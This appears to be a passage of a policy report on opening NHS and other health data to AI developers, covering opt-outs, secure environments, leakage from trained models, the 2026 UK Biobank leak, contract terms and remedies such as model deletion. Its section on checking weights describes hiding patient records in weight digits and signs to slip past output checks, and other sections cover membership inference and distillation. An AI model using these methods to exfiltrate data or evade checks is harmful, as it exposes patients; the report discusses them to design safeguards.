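On 21 August James Frith, the minister for health innovation, wrote to MPs that he was concerned about mistrust of Palantir and its effect on people's willingness to share data. He reported about 60,000 more national opt-outs in four months, compared with about 20,000 when the government announced the platform in 2023. Frith attributed the rise to media interest (Stanciuc, 2026, *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients*). Palantir was probably not the only cause, since *A State of the Nation*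 (2026), by Understanding Patient Data, which studies public attitudes to health data, links the spikes in May and June to cybersecurity incidents and worries about digital ID as well as to Palantir stories.

Patients who opt out in protest at Palantir still have their data on its platform, because NHS England classes the platform's current uses as direct care, which the national opt-out does not cover. But opting out does remove their data from medical research.

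The official rates put the 60,000 in proportion.

| Date | Patients with a national opt-out |
|---|---|
| 2016 (first count) | 2.2% |
| End of May 2021 | 2.77% |
| End of June 2021 | 4.97% |
| November 2021 | 5.39% |
| November 2024 | 5.40% |
| 23 June 2026 | 5.7% |

England has more than 60 million registered patients, so 60,000 opt-outs add about 0.1 percentage points to the opt-out rate. The 2021 plan led to 22 times as many opt-outs in a single month. According to Stanciuc, Frith wrote in a letter that the plan raised the rate from below 1% to above 5%, but the official starting rate was 2.77%.

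HDRS's figure also differs from the official one. Ivarsson told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee on 2 June that "around 3% to 5%" of people opt out, but the national rate two days earlier was 5.62%. She may have been combining the two types of opt-out, since the type 1 rate is 3.3%. The national rate has been above 5% since 2021.

### What people think of companies and profit

In a May 2026 survey of 1,279 UK adults, described in Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*, 89% were comfortable with the use of their own health data, but 49% said this depended on the situation. About 46% supported the NHS working with universities, 42% with drug companies and 35% with technology companies. Only 35% supported using patient data to develop AI and digital tools.

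Profit is more divisive. Lagerstedt (2023) reports a Boston Consulting Group survey from the same year on whether people were comfortable with health data generating profit:

- 6% were comfortable in any scenario.
- 25% were comfortable if it also produced a public benefit.
- 35% were comfortable if some of the profit went back into the health system.
- 29% were uncomfortable with any profit.

About two-thirds of people would accept profit on some terms, but nearly all of them want something in return. No fee or royalty would satisfy another 29%, which is five times the share of people who have a national opt-out.

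People remain suspicious of companies even after longer discussion. For NHS England's *National engagement on data* (2025), 106 people spent 18 hours considering what choices patients should have. The project also interviewed 72 people from groups that research often misses and surveyed 2,006 others. Of the 106, 77% would accept losing the right to opt out of the use of their data for planning, which they saw as part of a social contract with a free health service. But participants wanted to keep the opt-out for research, partly because private companies might gain financially. De-identification and secure environments reassured most of the 106, but many of the transgender people, sex workers and survivors of domestic abuse among the 72 interviewees still feared misuse or wanted to be able to refuse uses they disapproved of.

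Attitudes to different forms of payment are hard to compare because surveys ask about them in different ways. About 70% of respondents to the NHS England survey described earlier supported fees that cover costs. In the Boston Consulting Group survey, sharing profit with the health system persuaded the largest group of respondents. Free NHS use of a product ought to satisfy people who ask for a public benefit, but those who want profit reinvested might think it a poor substitute, particularly if the product never reaches a clinic. To settle this, a survey would have to offer the same people all three forms of payment.

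People may care less about payment than about how their data is used. In an Australian survey, *Sharing Government Health Data With the Private Sector*, about 90% of those who wanted companies to ask permission first said it was important how their information was used, while only 63% said payment was important.

### How a few opt-outs can bias a model

Suppose a health service has records on 100,000 people, of whom 2,000 have a stigmatised illness, and 5% of the population opts out. If people with the illness opt out at the same rate as everyone else, 1,900 of them remain among 95,000 people, which is still 2%. If 30% of them opt out while the overall rate stays at 5%, 1,400 remain and their share falls to about 1.5%.

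| | Everyone | Opt out | Remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the illness | 2,000 | 600 | 1,400 |
| Without it | 98,000 | 4,400 | 93,600 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| Share with the illness | 2.0% | 12.0% | 1.5% |

A model trained on the remaining records would underestimate how common the illness is by about a quarter, although only one record in twenty is missing. Tests on held-back records from the same dataset would not reveal the error, because the same people are missing from those too. Collecting more records in the same way would not fix it either.

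Opt-outs can also create false links between illnesses. Tazare and colleagues simulated ten million people in whom anxiety and a rare cancer were unrelated. When both conditions affected the chance of opting out, the remaining records could show a link between them, which a model would learn as if it were real.

Opt-out rates differ between groups. In June 2021 the rate was 1.4% for children under ten and 6.4% for people in their thirties, and it ranged from 2.3% in Doncaster to 11.4% in Oldham. Because the NHS publishes these rates, developers can partly correct for age and place by giving more weight to records from groups that opt out more often. They cannot do the same for diagnoses, because an opt-out removes the patient's whole record.

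Lewis and Hardelid calculated the largest error that opt-outs could have caused in the figures. Oldham's published rate of very low birth weight was 1.2%, but the true rate would have been 11.2% if every birth missing through an opt-out had been in that category. Nobody thinks that happened, but the published data cannot rule it out.

medConfidential objects that researchers' warnings are always hypothetical, and that opt-outs have had no material effect on any project that looked for one. It is right that the evidence is thin. *An Analytical Approach to Privacy and Performance Trade-Offs in Healthcare Data Sharing* (2025) found that models predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, got significantly worse without vulnerable groups' records. But excluding whole groups is a much harsher test than losing scattered individuals. Tazare and colleagues themselves say that nobody can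 quantify the effect with the data researchers have.

NHS England could probably publish how common each major diagnosis is among people who have opted out and among everyone else, leaving out any numbers small enough to identify someone. It receives hospital records even for people who have opted out, and the opt-out doesn't cover simple counts.

Asking everyone for permission first would probably make the data less representative. *REPRESENT*, a study of more than 40,000 Swiss hospital patients, found that 64% had not given consent under an opt-in system. Patients who had consented were older, better off, more likely to have cancer and less likely to have dementia.

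### Does payment make the exchange fairer?

HDRS's leaders believe people will accept charging if the value returns to the health service. Ivarsson told the Lords that patients and the public are "largely comfortable" with commercial use on that condition. On this view, publishing the price addresses the fear of exploitation that Tennison describes, because people can see what companies give back.

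medConfidential worries about what the money does to the seller. In medConfidential's *The new Health Data Research Service could be good*, it argues that smaller secure environments will always face pressure to weaken their own rules for gain. It alleges that London's keeps its customers' names secret to protect its income. A body that depends on fees also has a reason to take a generous view of what counts as public benefit, and patients may find its promises about privacy harder to believe.

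None of the three rises in opt-outs followed a change in price, and CPRD has charged companies for years without a comparable rise. But this history does not settle the argument, because few people may have known there were fees to object to. In a 2020 survey of about 2,000 people by Understanding Patient Data and the Ada Lovelace Institute, 63% did not know that the NHS gives companies access to data.

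HDRS could test how payment terms affect opt-outs by writing to patients at randomly chosen family doctors' practices. Every letter would describe the same research and explain how to opt out. Some would add that companies pay a fee, others that the NHS gets free products or a share of profits, and the rest would not mention payment. NHS Digital's *National Data Opt-Out open data dashboard* already gives the opt-out rate for each practice, so researchers could compare patients' actual choices.

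In a May 2026 survey, 27% of people thought they had already opted out, about five times the official opt-out rate. These people were more confident than average in the NHS's data protection, and Understanding Patient Data interprets this as a sign that opting out reflects informed caution. But most of them are probably not registered as opted out, so their confidence is weak evidence about the views of people who are.

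To test medConfidential's fear, researchers could compare how often a secure environment refused commercial requests, or demanded changes to them, before and after it came to depend on fees. If refusals fell as money ran short, and the requests had not improved, medConfidential would have a strong case. Outsiders could check this only if the environments published the requests they turn down as well as those they approve.

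## Training inside secure environments

A secure environment has to prevent patients' records from leaving, including anything a trained model has absorbed from them. In April 2026, sellers on a Chinese shopping site offered records from UK Biobank's research platform. UK Biobank did not check the files that users took out of the platform.

### The Five Safes

Most British environments follow the Five Safes, a framework that the Office for National Statistics first developed, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026). A data controller has to be satisfied on five points:

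- Safe people: users have training and answer for what they do.
- Safe projects: the use is appropriate and has approval.
- Safe settings: the computing system prevents unauthorised use.
- Safe data: the records hold no more identifying detail than the project needs.
- Safe outputs: nothing leaves that could identify someone.

*Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), guidance that the Department of Health and Social Care published in July, centres on the same framework.

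The five protections depend on one another. A hospital can show researchers detailed records because it has vetted the researchers and checks what they take away. Without the output check, one dishonest user can defeat the other four protections. medConfidential adds in *The Adolescent Health Study* that the framework cannot protect patients if the body in charge of their data chooses to misuse it.

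### From application to trained model

Suppose a university wants to train a model that predicts hospital admissions. Drawing on experience as an NHS England data scientist, Pearson writes in *Balancing Intellectual Property & Innovation* that an application for national data typically takes three to six months, and ethics approval two to four. If the team needs identifiable records without patients' consent, review by another committee takes three to six months. These reviews can run in parallel.

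Engineers then link the records by NHS number, destroy the key that connects them to those numbers, and leave out every variable the committee did not approve. The team gets a workspace that other teams cannot see and that closes on a fixed date.

The environment usually has no internet connection, so the team must write its code inside or ask staff to bring it in. This is a bigger obstacle for AI than for statistics, because developers routinely start from models and software that other people have published. A company may also be reluctant to load its own valuable model onto someone else's computers. Imports are also a risk for the data controller, because a program could be designed to smuggle records out. UK Biobank is adding controls on uploads from untrusted sources, according to its *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*.

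Training also needs far more computing power than most environments were built for. According to the poster *Foresight-SDE*, NHS England's national environment had no cluster of AI chips until the poster's research team set one up for a model called Foresight. HDRS is talking to the government about what public computing power it could use.

While the team works, the operator logs who opens which data and what they run. The logs help establish what happened, but they don't prevent misuse. UK Biobank was still working through its platform's logs weeks after the 2026 incident, and warned that they might be incomplete.

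Finally, the team asks to take its results out, and a checker decides.

### Why weights are harder to check than a table

A checker can read a table and, if it shows that three people in a small town had a rare cancer, hide the figure or merge the town with its neighbours. Many secure environments do this for any count below about ten.

Nobody can read a file of weights this way, because each weight reflects a little of many records and no single number corresponds to a patient. Some simpler models, such as support vector machines, are worse because they store some of their training records, so anyone with the file has those records.

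A dishonest developer can also hide data in a model's weights. In 2017 Congzheng Song and colleagues stored training data in the least significant digits of a model's weights without making the model less accurate. In the disease model Delphi-2M, using two of the four bytes in each weight would give 4.4 megabytes of hidden space. If a dated diagnosis takes four bytes and each person has ten diagnoses, that is enough for the histories of 110,000 people. A checker could erase this data by rounding the weights, usually with little loss of accuracy. But Song's team also hid data in each weight's sign, positive or negative, which rounding does not change.

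### What a model can reveal

Most developers are honest, but their models can still leak training data through memorisation, in which a model stores details of particular training examples and can reproduce them. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 600 passages of training text from the language model GPT-2, including people's names and phone numbers.

Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Models usually make smaller errors on examples they were trained on. If a model predicts a woman's medical history much better than similar models trained without her record, her record was probably in the training data. That is serious if the model was trained on patients of an HIV clinic, but it reveals almost nothing if the training data covered nearly everyone in England. Memorisation is then the main worry.

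The measurements on health records are fairly reassuring so far:

- Eric Lehman and colleagues (2021) trained a language model on American hospital notes and found that simple probing could not meaningfully recover which patient had which condition. They warned that better attacks might.
- Abhyuday Jagannatha and colleagues (2021) tried membership inference on models of clinical text and measured leakage of up to 7%, roughly the gap between how often the attack flagged people in the training data and people outside it. Larger models leaked more.
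- Sana Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) designed tests for models trained on coded records. The more an attacker already knew about a patient, the more the model gave away.

Tonekaboni's result matters most for deciding whether to release a model. An attacker gains little if they must already know a dozen dated test results to learn one more, but a lot if they need only an age and a rare diagnosis. A checker should therefore test the model separately on patients with unusual histories instead of relying on an average.

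A failed attack is also weak evidence that new kinds of attack will fail. UK Biobank's oversight committee found a lack of hard evidence on how easily people could be re-identified from health data, and called for outside research that accounts for the next generation of AI (UK Biobank, 2026).

### Four ways to handle the model

**Releasing the weights** does not reduce the model's accuracy. Before release, the environment's operator should attack the model to test whether it leaks training data. Ten days of that work would cost £5,000 at Barts Health's daily rate. After release, the developer can use the model anywhere, and the state can limit that use only through a contract.

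The operator can keep the model's weights inside the secure environment and sell its predictions. A hospital sends in a scan and gets back a prediction. Keeping the weights inside doesn't make the model less accurate, but somebody has to run it. At Barts's prices, one H100 machine costs about £62,000 a year including the handling charge, or 62p per prediction at 100,000 predictions a year. The service would also need staff, and clinics would depend on a research platform staying open. A customer who buys enough predictions can use them to train a copy of the model, a technique called distillation, so the operator has to limit and monitor queries.

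**Differentially private training** caps how far any one example can shift the model's weights at each step, then adds random noise to the combined update. Adding or removing one example can then change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a very small chance of failure. A smaller ε means stronger protection. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, which is strong protection. At ε = 8 it is nearly 3,000, which is a weak formal guarantee, although models trained at this level often resist known attacks well.

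The loss of accuracy varies. Soroosh Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 193,311 chest X-rays, and its AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 with ε at about 8. The loss is much greater for general language models. In 2025 Google trained VaultGemma, a model with a billion weights, with ε at no more than 2, and reported that it performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. The noise also tends to hurt predictions for rare diseases most, because the method limits each patient's influence and there are few patients to learn from. The method also needs more computing. If training on an H100 took three months instead of one, the extra cost at Barts would be about £9,400 before the handling charge.

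A buyer should also ask what counts as an example. If a patient has 40 scans and the method protects each scan separately, ε applies to a single scan, and the patient gets much less protection.

**Federated learning trains a model across sites without pooling their data.** Each site, such as a hospital, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the changes in the weights to a coordinator, which averages them and sends the result back for another round. If a hospital with 30,000 scans raises a weight by 0.04 and one with 10,000 raises it by 0.08, the average change, weighted by number of scans, is 0.05.

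Ittai Dayan and colleagues (2021) used this method at 20 hospitals to predict how much oxygen Covid patients would need. The shared model's AUC was on average 16% higher than that of the models hospitals trained alone. Federated models usually perform nearly as well as models trained on pooled data, but can do worse when hospitals record data differently. Every site also needs its own computer. If all 11 of England's regional environments rented an H100 for three months, they would pay about £154,000 in total, compared with £14,000 for a single site, though each would have less data to process.

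*Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) applies federated learning to generative models of patients' histories. A model trained this way still needs to be checked, because its final weights can contain memorised records. Ligeng Zhu and colleagues also showed in 2019 that someone who sees the updates a site sends can sometimes reconstruct the training images.

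| Option | Accuracy | Main extra cost | Who controls the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the weights | No loss | Privacy tests, perhaps £5,000 | Developer |
| Sell answers only | No loss | About £62,000 a year per machine, plus staff | State |
| Add noise | Small to large loss | Longer training | Whoever holds the weights |
| Train across sites | Usually a small loss | A computer at every site | Whoever holds the final weights |

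The options can be combined, and the right choice depends on the model. Release seems reasonable for a small scan-reading model that has withstood privacy attacks targeting the most unusual patients in its training data. A large generative model trained on detailed patient histories is a much better candidate for staying inside the secure environment, because it can memorise more and nobody yet knows how to test it thoroughly.

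### What HDRS allows

Ivarsson, the chief executive of HDRS, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee in June 2026 that "at the moment" developers may train AI models on health data only in "air-locked" environments. The data cannot leave these environments, all activity must be audited, and outputs must be reviewed before release.

The rule does not specify whether a trained model is an output, which can leave after review, or should be treated like the data, which cannot. The US National Institutes of Health treats generative models trained on its controlled genomic data like the data itself. Ivarsson told the peers that HDRS would treat everything in the training process as sensitive health data, which suggests caution. But Blackwood, the chair of HDRS, praised a cancer algorithm developed with Genomics England that is already in use, so HDRS presumably expects some models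 to reach clinics.

Ivarsson promised a technical strategy for late summer, and a test for releasing weights would belong there. How to train on data spread across many sites was also unresolved in June. Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), a separate research institute with a similar name, had published its own AI strategy in March. *HDR UK's AI Strategy* (Walker, 2026) lists making secure environments "ready and safe for AI use" among the institute's priorities, but gives no rule on when a model may leave them.

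### Foresight

The largest British test of training inside a secure environment is Foresight, a model that researchers at University College London and King's College London built in NHS England's national environment. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* compares it to autocomplete for medical timelines. They trained it on more than 10 billion events, such as diagnoses and prescriptions, between November 2018 and December 2023, from the de-identified records of about 57 million people. The team's poster gives 51 million patients and 13 billion events. Amazon and Databricks supplied the computing but had no access to the data or the model, and the model must stay inside the environment.

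The dispute was about purpose, because NHS England had collected family doctors' records during the pandemic for Covid research only, and the universities announced Foresight in May 2025 as a general tool for predicting healthcare needs. The joint IT committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners objected that nobody had consulted it, and asked NHS England to refer the matter to the ICO. NHS England paused the project.

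NHS England's case study lists uses "beyond COVID-19-related research" as a future aim, which suggests that the researchers saw the pandemic as a starting point. Supporters could still argue that a model of Covid's effects has to cover almost every kind of illness and treatment, because Covid affected almost all of them. According to medConfidential, the government issued a new legal direction in 2026 that lets researchers reuse the family doctors' records. A similar project might therefore be lawful now, but doctors and patients were told something different when the NHS collected the data.

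There is still little evidence of how well the national model works. *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (medConfidential, 2026) reports that the team's August 2026 preprint contains no results from the environment, because the researchers had not asked for any output checks before the pause. medConfidential therefore asks what the 2025 claims of success were based on. It gives three possible answers: checked results exist, the claims had no basis, or the team broke the Five Safes. HDR UK, which arranged the team's access, does not appear to have answered publicly.

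Much of the 2025 publicity about Foresight was about its potential. Richard Dobson, who co-led the work, said in King's College London's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025) that the data were "broad but shallow", and he hoped to add doctors' notes and test results. An earlier version of Foresight did have such notes. Zeljko Kraljevic and colleagues tested it on hospital records and reported in 2024 that a patient's next disorder was among its ten most likely predictions 68% to 88% of the time, depending on the dataset. The national model might do worse because its records are less detailed, or better because it has many more patients.

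medConfidential also argues that no large model of this kind should ever leave. Researchers should test it inside and export only what they learn, such as which patients benefit from a drug. That works for research, where a finding can be written down and other scientists can challenge it. It doesn't work for a scan reader, which is useful only when it runs on new scans. Selling answers from inside would meet most of medConfidential's concern and still let hospitals use the product.

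### How UK Biobank lost control of its data

UK Biobank is outside the NHS, but its platform worked much like an NHS environment. On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff looked through more than 160 listings. Most offered statistics that were already public or help with analysis, but three appeared to offer individual participants' records, including one that described data on all 500,000 participants.

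One leak began when a postgraduate at the Second Xiangya Hospital, who was not registered on the project, used a colleague's login. Another began when a temporary employee at Tongji Hospital did the same. The third is still unexplained, because a screenshot in the listing matched one hospital's project but the dataset matched another's.

A gap in the software let the users export the records. Since August 2024 the platform had marked UK Biobank's own files as non-downloadable, but researchers could still download their results, and nobody checked them. UK Biobank believes that the sellers altered the data and took them out as if they were results. In March, medConfidential's *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) had noted the apparent lack of output checks. UK Biobank also knew about it, because in 2025 it had agreed with NHS England and the government not to put family doctors' records on the platform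 until it had such checks.

Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data, although a firm it hired obtained a sample from one seller. The committee admits that its account relies heavily on what the hospitals reported, which it had little chance to verify. The records had no names or NHS numbers, and UK Biobank knows of nobody who has been re-identified without their cooperation. It concedes that a determined person could re-identify someone by combining the records with public information.

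UK Biobank closed the platform to all researchers, banned the hospitals involved, and accepted nine recommendations, including a dedicated security team and an outside review of its systems. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, announced a phased reopening from September. At first, researchers would not be able to download anything. Staff would then check a limited number of outputs by hand, and an automated system would take over by early 2027. That system is expected to cost £2 million, according to a notice on Find a Tender.

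The reopening was late. According to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源* (2026), an outside security firm confirmed in October that the platform was secure, but UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that supply health records. The reopening may now be close, since the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to discuss the "staged reopening" on 16 December. Thousands of legitimate projects lost at least six months because the platform lacked a check that would have cost far less than the closure. The new system will also have to deal with trained models, because software that looks for rows of patient data will not find records hidden in weights.

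### Who holds the copy

UK Biobank could shut its platform within days, but it could not cut off access to data that researchers had already downloaded. From 2012 to 2024, it let approved researchers download records to their own computers, provided they deleted the records when the project ended. Some researchers accidentally posted data online. One file contained hospital diagnoses for more than 400,000 participants, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* (2026).

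*UK Biobank seeks to recall downloads after health data breach* (Moran, 2026) reports that UK Biobank is trying to recall the downloads. Its contracts allow audits, and institutions that have not confirmed deletion will not regain access to the platform. Losing access matters to a university that needs next year's data, but a laboratory that already has everything it wants can ignore the threat. UK Biobank would then have to sue, possibly in a foreign court, over a file that can be copied in seconds.

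NHS England was in a much stronger position with Foresight. It held the records, controlled the computers and had the only copy of the weights, so it could stop the project without going to court or relying on anyone's promise to delete them. A state in that position can also set conditions for releasing the model, such as a privacy test or a payment. It should publish those conditions before training starts, because a company that has spent millions on a model will accept almost any terms to get it released, and other companies will notice if the state exploits this.

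## Conditions in existing access agreements and how they are enforced

Many older agreements let users hold a copy of the data, so the state depends on the contract to control what happens to it. These contracts impose sensible duties, but public bodies have seldom punished breaches, and many of the duties are poorly suited to trained models.

### What NHS England's contracts require

An organisation that receives data from NHS England signs a framework contract, with general rules on security, confidentiality and destroying data. According to NHS England's *Contract and agreements*, it also signs a data sharing agreement for each project, which lists the datasets and states their purpose. NHS England's *Terms and conditions for the purchase and use of Secure Data Environment* adds further duties for projects in the secure environment:

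- Permitted purpose: users may do only what their data sharing agreement allows, and any AI work needs explicit authorisation there.
- Re-identification: users who bring in their own records must not do anything that "materially increases the risk of re-identifying Data Subjects".
- Security: users must pass identity checks and NHS England's own tests, and connect from abroad only from approved places.
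- Passing on: only named users may see the data, and the organisation can't transfer its contract without consent.
- Publication: users must publish their code and methods within 12 months of first storing the code in the environment's version control system.
- Audit: NHS England may inspect how an organisation uses the environment, including the organisation's own systems and buildings.
- Deletion: NHS England can delete everything in the workspace when the contract ends.

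The publication duty is unusually strong. A company that trained a model in the environment and took results out would have to publish its training code, which competitors could then use for free and without crediting the company. The duty apparently doesn't cover the model's weights.

The standard terms permit AI work but barely cover the model it produces. They define an output as "aggregated data with small numbers suppressed", and checkers expect tables, text or images. A file of model weights fits neither description, so a developer would have no clear right to export a model and could lose it when the contract expired. Because the standard terms override the data sharing agreement where the two conflict, permission to export a model would have to be in the signed contract form.

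NHS England's *A guide to effective NHS data partnerships* (2023) advises hospitals to settle at the start who will own anything a project creates. It suggests that a marketable product should generally belong to the partner with experience of selling such products, usually the company. A hospital that follows this advice won't have an owner's rights over the model, so it needs the contract to restrict the model.

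Even the terms on who may see the data can be vague. In February 2025, NHS England's advisory group on data questioned an application that limited access to "employees or agents" (*AGD minutes*, 2025). The group asked who counted as an agent, and wanted a consistent approach because the framework contract uses the same word. The definition could matter a great deal for a technology group with dozens of subsidiaries and contractors.

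### What the auditors found

NHS England's auditors record an "agreement nonconformity" when an organisation has broken a term of its contract, even if the breach is minor. NHS England's *Data Sharing Audits* gives the example of an organisation that keeps data at a secure site other than the one it named.

In May 2026 NHS England recorded five nonconformities at an Oxford University unit that compiles bowel cancer data, and rated the risk as medium. Someone had processed data outside the UK without telling NHS England, a problem the unit corrected during the audit. The unit also shared data with other organisations without auditing them or publishing a register of them, although its agreement required both. The other audits that year found one nonconformity each at Bristol, Leeds and Cambridge. At Bristol, nobody had sent NHS England a new data access policy. NHS England rated the risk at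 Leeds and Cambridge as low.

Breaches like Oxford's had happened before. In late 2015 NHS Digital wrote to every organisation holding its data after discovering that several were storing it on Amazon servers in Ireland. A few months later it found that the company Methods Analytics was also holding data outside the UK, according to medConfidential's list of breaches.

A good audit result can also be misleading. NHS England audited UK Biobank in March 2025 and rated the risk as low, 13 months before sellers offered its data online. The auditors sampled 25 of the research projects that UK Biobank supplied, but they worked from UK Biobank's own documents. They noticed that it never asked researchers for proof of how they had deleted their data or from which storage, but they did not mention the missing output check in their published report.

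### Few breaches, fewer penalties

Medical Xpress' *Hundreds of patient data breaches are left unpunished, reveals The BMJ* (2022) summarises an investigation of seven years of these audits. Hundreds of organisations had broken their agreements, and none had lost access as a result. The drug company GSK and Imperial College London were among those with "high risk" breaches. Virgin Care had received identifiable records from local NHS commissioners without NHS Digital's permission. It kept the auditors out for several weeks and refused to delete the data.

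NHS Digital argued that cutting off commissioners would stop them from arranging services, and that cutting off a clinical trial would waste its benefits. NHS England has kept much the same policy. It can suspend an organisation's access, require it to destroy data, or report it to the data protection regulator, but it weighs any penalty against the possible harm to patient care. The concern is reasonable, but the policy gives the organisations the NHS depends on most the least reason to fear penalties, and a drug company that commits a breach can expect an action plan rather than a ban. Smaller penalties, such as a fixed charge for each serious breach, would probably deter more breaches because officials would be willing to use them.

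UK Biobank was much tougher in 2026, when it closed its platform and banned four Chinese hospitals, two of them while it was still investigating how their data had reached a seller. But UK Biobank reports that its own monitoring missed every listing, and that an independent expert concluded it might never have known of the sale without the anonymous tip-off.

### Fines and exclusion in the European Health Data Space

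The European Health Data Space regulation will let public bodies impose heavier penalties than NHS England can under its contracts. From March 2029, a company can apply to a national health data access body for a permit to use patient records in a secure environment. Companies can apply to use genetic data and some other categories from March 2031.

The permitted purposes include scientific research, official statistics, and training and testing AI systems. A user may not process the records to set insurance premiums, decide on job offers, target advertising, or develop harmful products, such as tobacco or anything designed to be addictive.

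Users may not try to re-identify anyone or share the data with people the permit does not cover. They must publish their results, in anonymous form, within 18 months of finishing the work, though the access body can extend this deadline. This should make it harder for a drug company to hide a disappointing finding. An AI developer could presumably comply by publishing how well its model performed without releasing the weights.

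A user who re-identifies people, removes personal data from the secure environment or processes data for a forbidden purpose can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for other breaches of the permit is half that. The access body can also revoke the permit and, where national law allows, bar the user from all such data for up to five years.

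These are large sums, but a company will also consider its chance of being caught. Suppose a forbidden use is worth €3 million to a company and the authorities detect one such breach in ten. The fine must exceed €30 million to make the breach unprofitable on average. Only a company with turnover above €750 million can be fined that much, so a smaller one might still profit from the breach. Better detection would deter smaller companies more than a higher fine would.

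The regulation is also less clear about models than about records. Users may download only non-personal data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, advised that a model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it is insignificant. A model that fails this test could not be downloaded. If a model passes and is downloaded, the ban on insurance pricing may no longer apply, because it covers processing the records. An insurer that bought the model could argue that it had never processed them.

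### The National Institutes of Health extends a condition to the model

A US National Institutes of Health (NIH) notice that took effect in March 2025 bars researchers approved to use its controlled-access human genomic data from sharing generative models trained on the data, or the models' weights, outside the approved project. Researchers also may not keep the models after the project closes. NIH was concerned that such models could reveal their training data.

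The rule is easy to apply because NIH doesn't have to show that a particular model leaks data. It also supports a restriction from April 2025, when NIH barred institutions in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries from its controlled data. That ban would achieve little if an American laboratory could post a model containing the same information online.

NIH's rule is simple, but it prevents other scientists from checking a published result by running the model, and a university that has spent $500,000 on training must renew its project or destroy the model. The rule covers only generative models, although some simpler models store their training records outright. NIH also relies heavily on researchers' assurances, because many approved institutions keep the data, and therefore the models, on their own computers. But NIH funds many of those institutions, so they could lose more than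 access to one dataset if they broke the rule. Later in 2025, NIH asked for views on how researchers might share such models safely.

### The Genesis Mission leaves its terms to officials

The US Department of Energy is also trying to open its data to AI developers. Under the Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered on 24 November 2025, the department is to combine federal scientific datasets, supercomputers and AI models in one platform. Outside partners can use the platform to train models for subjects such as fusion and new materials. Much of the data comes from experiments and simulations, so espionage is a bigger worry than patients' privacy.

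The order leaves most terms to the department, which must write standard agreements on data use and model sharing, and decide who will own, license and sell what the partners develop. Officials must vet users, and partners must meet common cybersecurity standards and follow the rules on classified information, privacy and exports. The order does not require partners to pay a fee or a share of their income.

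In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. In February 2026 it published a list of 26 scientific challenges. Both announcements mostly covered research goals and did not settle who would own a model trained on federal data. The department had until 21 August 2026 to show the platform working on at least one challenge, and the pressure to admit partners quickly weakened its negotiating position.

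In the United States, researchers can generally use the department's laboratories for free if they intend to publish, while companies that want to keep results private pay the full cost. Under the usual joint research agreement, a company can own what its staff invent, and the government gets a free licence to use the invention. Model weights may not count as an invention, so if the laboratories are meant to get a copy of the model, the agreement should require it.

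### Remedies when the model is already outside

Suppose a company takes a scan-reading model out of a secure environment under terms that forbid using it to price insurance, then sells it to an insurer. Most of the remedies the state could try work better on data than on model weights.

Suspension is the fastest way to enforce an access agreement. NHS England can cut off a workspace while it investigates a possible breach. This stops further training there but has no effect on a model that the user has already exported.

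Damages compensate for a loss, and the state's loss from a breach is hard to measure. The greatest harm may be that patients trust the NHS less, but NHS England's terms rule out claims for damaged goodwill unless the breach was deliberate. English courts can sometimes award the fee that the owner of confidential information could reasonably have charged for permission to use it. A contract can also fix the sum due for a breach in advance, and the courts will usually enforce it if it isn't out of all proportion to the interest it protects. Neither remedy helps much if the company is close to insolvency, as Sensyne was in 2022.

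A ban on future access matters only to users who need more data, so the insurer, which never asked for access, could ignore it. A banned company might also reapply through a new subsidiary, so a ban should cover the whole corporate group.

Deleting the model most directly removes the benefit a company gained from misusing data. The US Federal Trade Commission has ordered this several times, mostly in settlements. In 2021 it required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete the facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy any models built on data it had collected from children without their parents' permission, and pay $1.5 million. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete facial recognition models and tell other companies that held them to do the same.

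NHS England's terms might support a similar demand. When a contract ends, each side must destroy material "containing, reflecting, incorporating or based on" the other's confidential information, and certify the destruction in writing. A trained model is arguably based on patients' records. The company would reply that the model was no longer confidential because NHS England had approved it as an anonymous output. A clause that explicitly covered the model would avoid this dispute.

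Deletion still depends on finding every copy. Facebook learned in 2015 that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had its users' data, and accepted written assurances that the data had been deleted. In 2018 journalists reported that copies still existed. Copies of model weights are just as easy to hide. In February 2023 Meta began giving its first Llama model to approved researchers for non-commercial use. Within about two weeks someone had posted the weights publicly, and Meta could not recall them.

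Selling a model adds a legal problem, because a contract binds only the parties to it. UK Biobank ran into this problem in April 2026, when it found a screenshot apparently showing its data in materials from MUMDATA, a Chinese training company. It traced the screenshot to a project at Soochow University and wrote to the university to demand that the data be removed from MUMDATA's materials. In English law, a buyer who knows that a model came from a breach of confidence may be liable, but an innocent buyer has a much better defence. The original contract should therefore forbid any sale unless the buyer accepts the same conditions, including deletion.

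Deletion orders are hardest to enforce after distillation, which means training a second model on the first one's answers. If an insurer does this and then deletes the original model, it has complied with an order that covers only the original. Even if the order also covers derived models, the state has to prove that the second model was trained on the first one's answers.

A state could test whether a company's model was trained on patient data by planting a few invented patients in the data. If the model predicts these patients' histories far better than chance, it was probably trained on them. A handful of false records among millions would not distort research. But a second model trained only on the first one's answers about ordinary patients would probably never learn the invented records. The state would then need the company's training records, but NHS England's right to audit covers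 use of the secure environment, not models that have left it.

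## Whether access conditions can require safety testing

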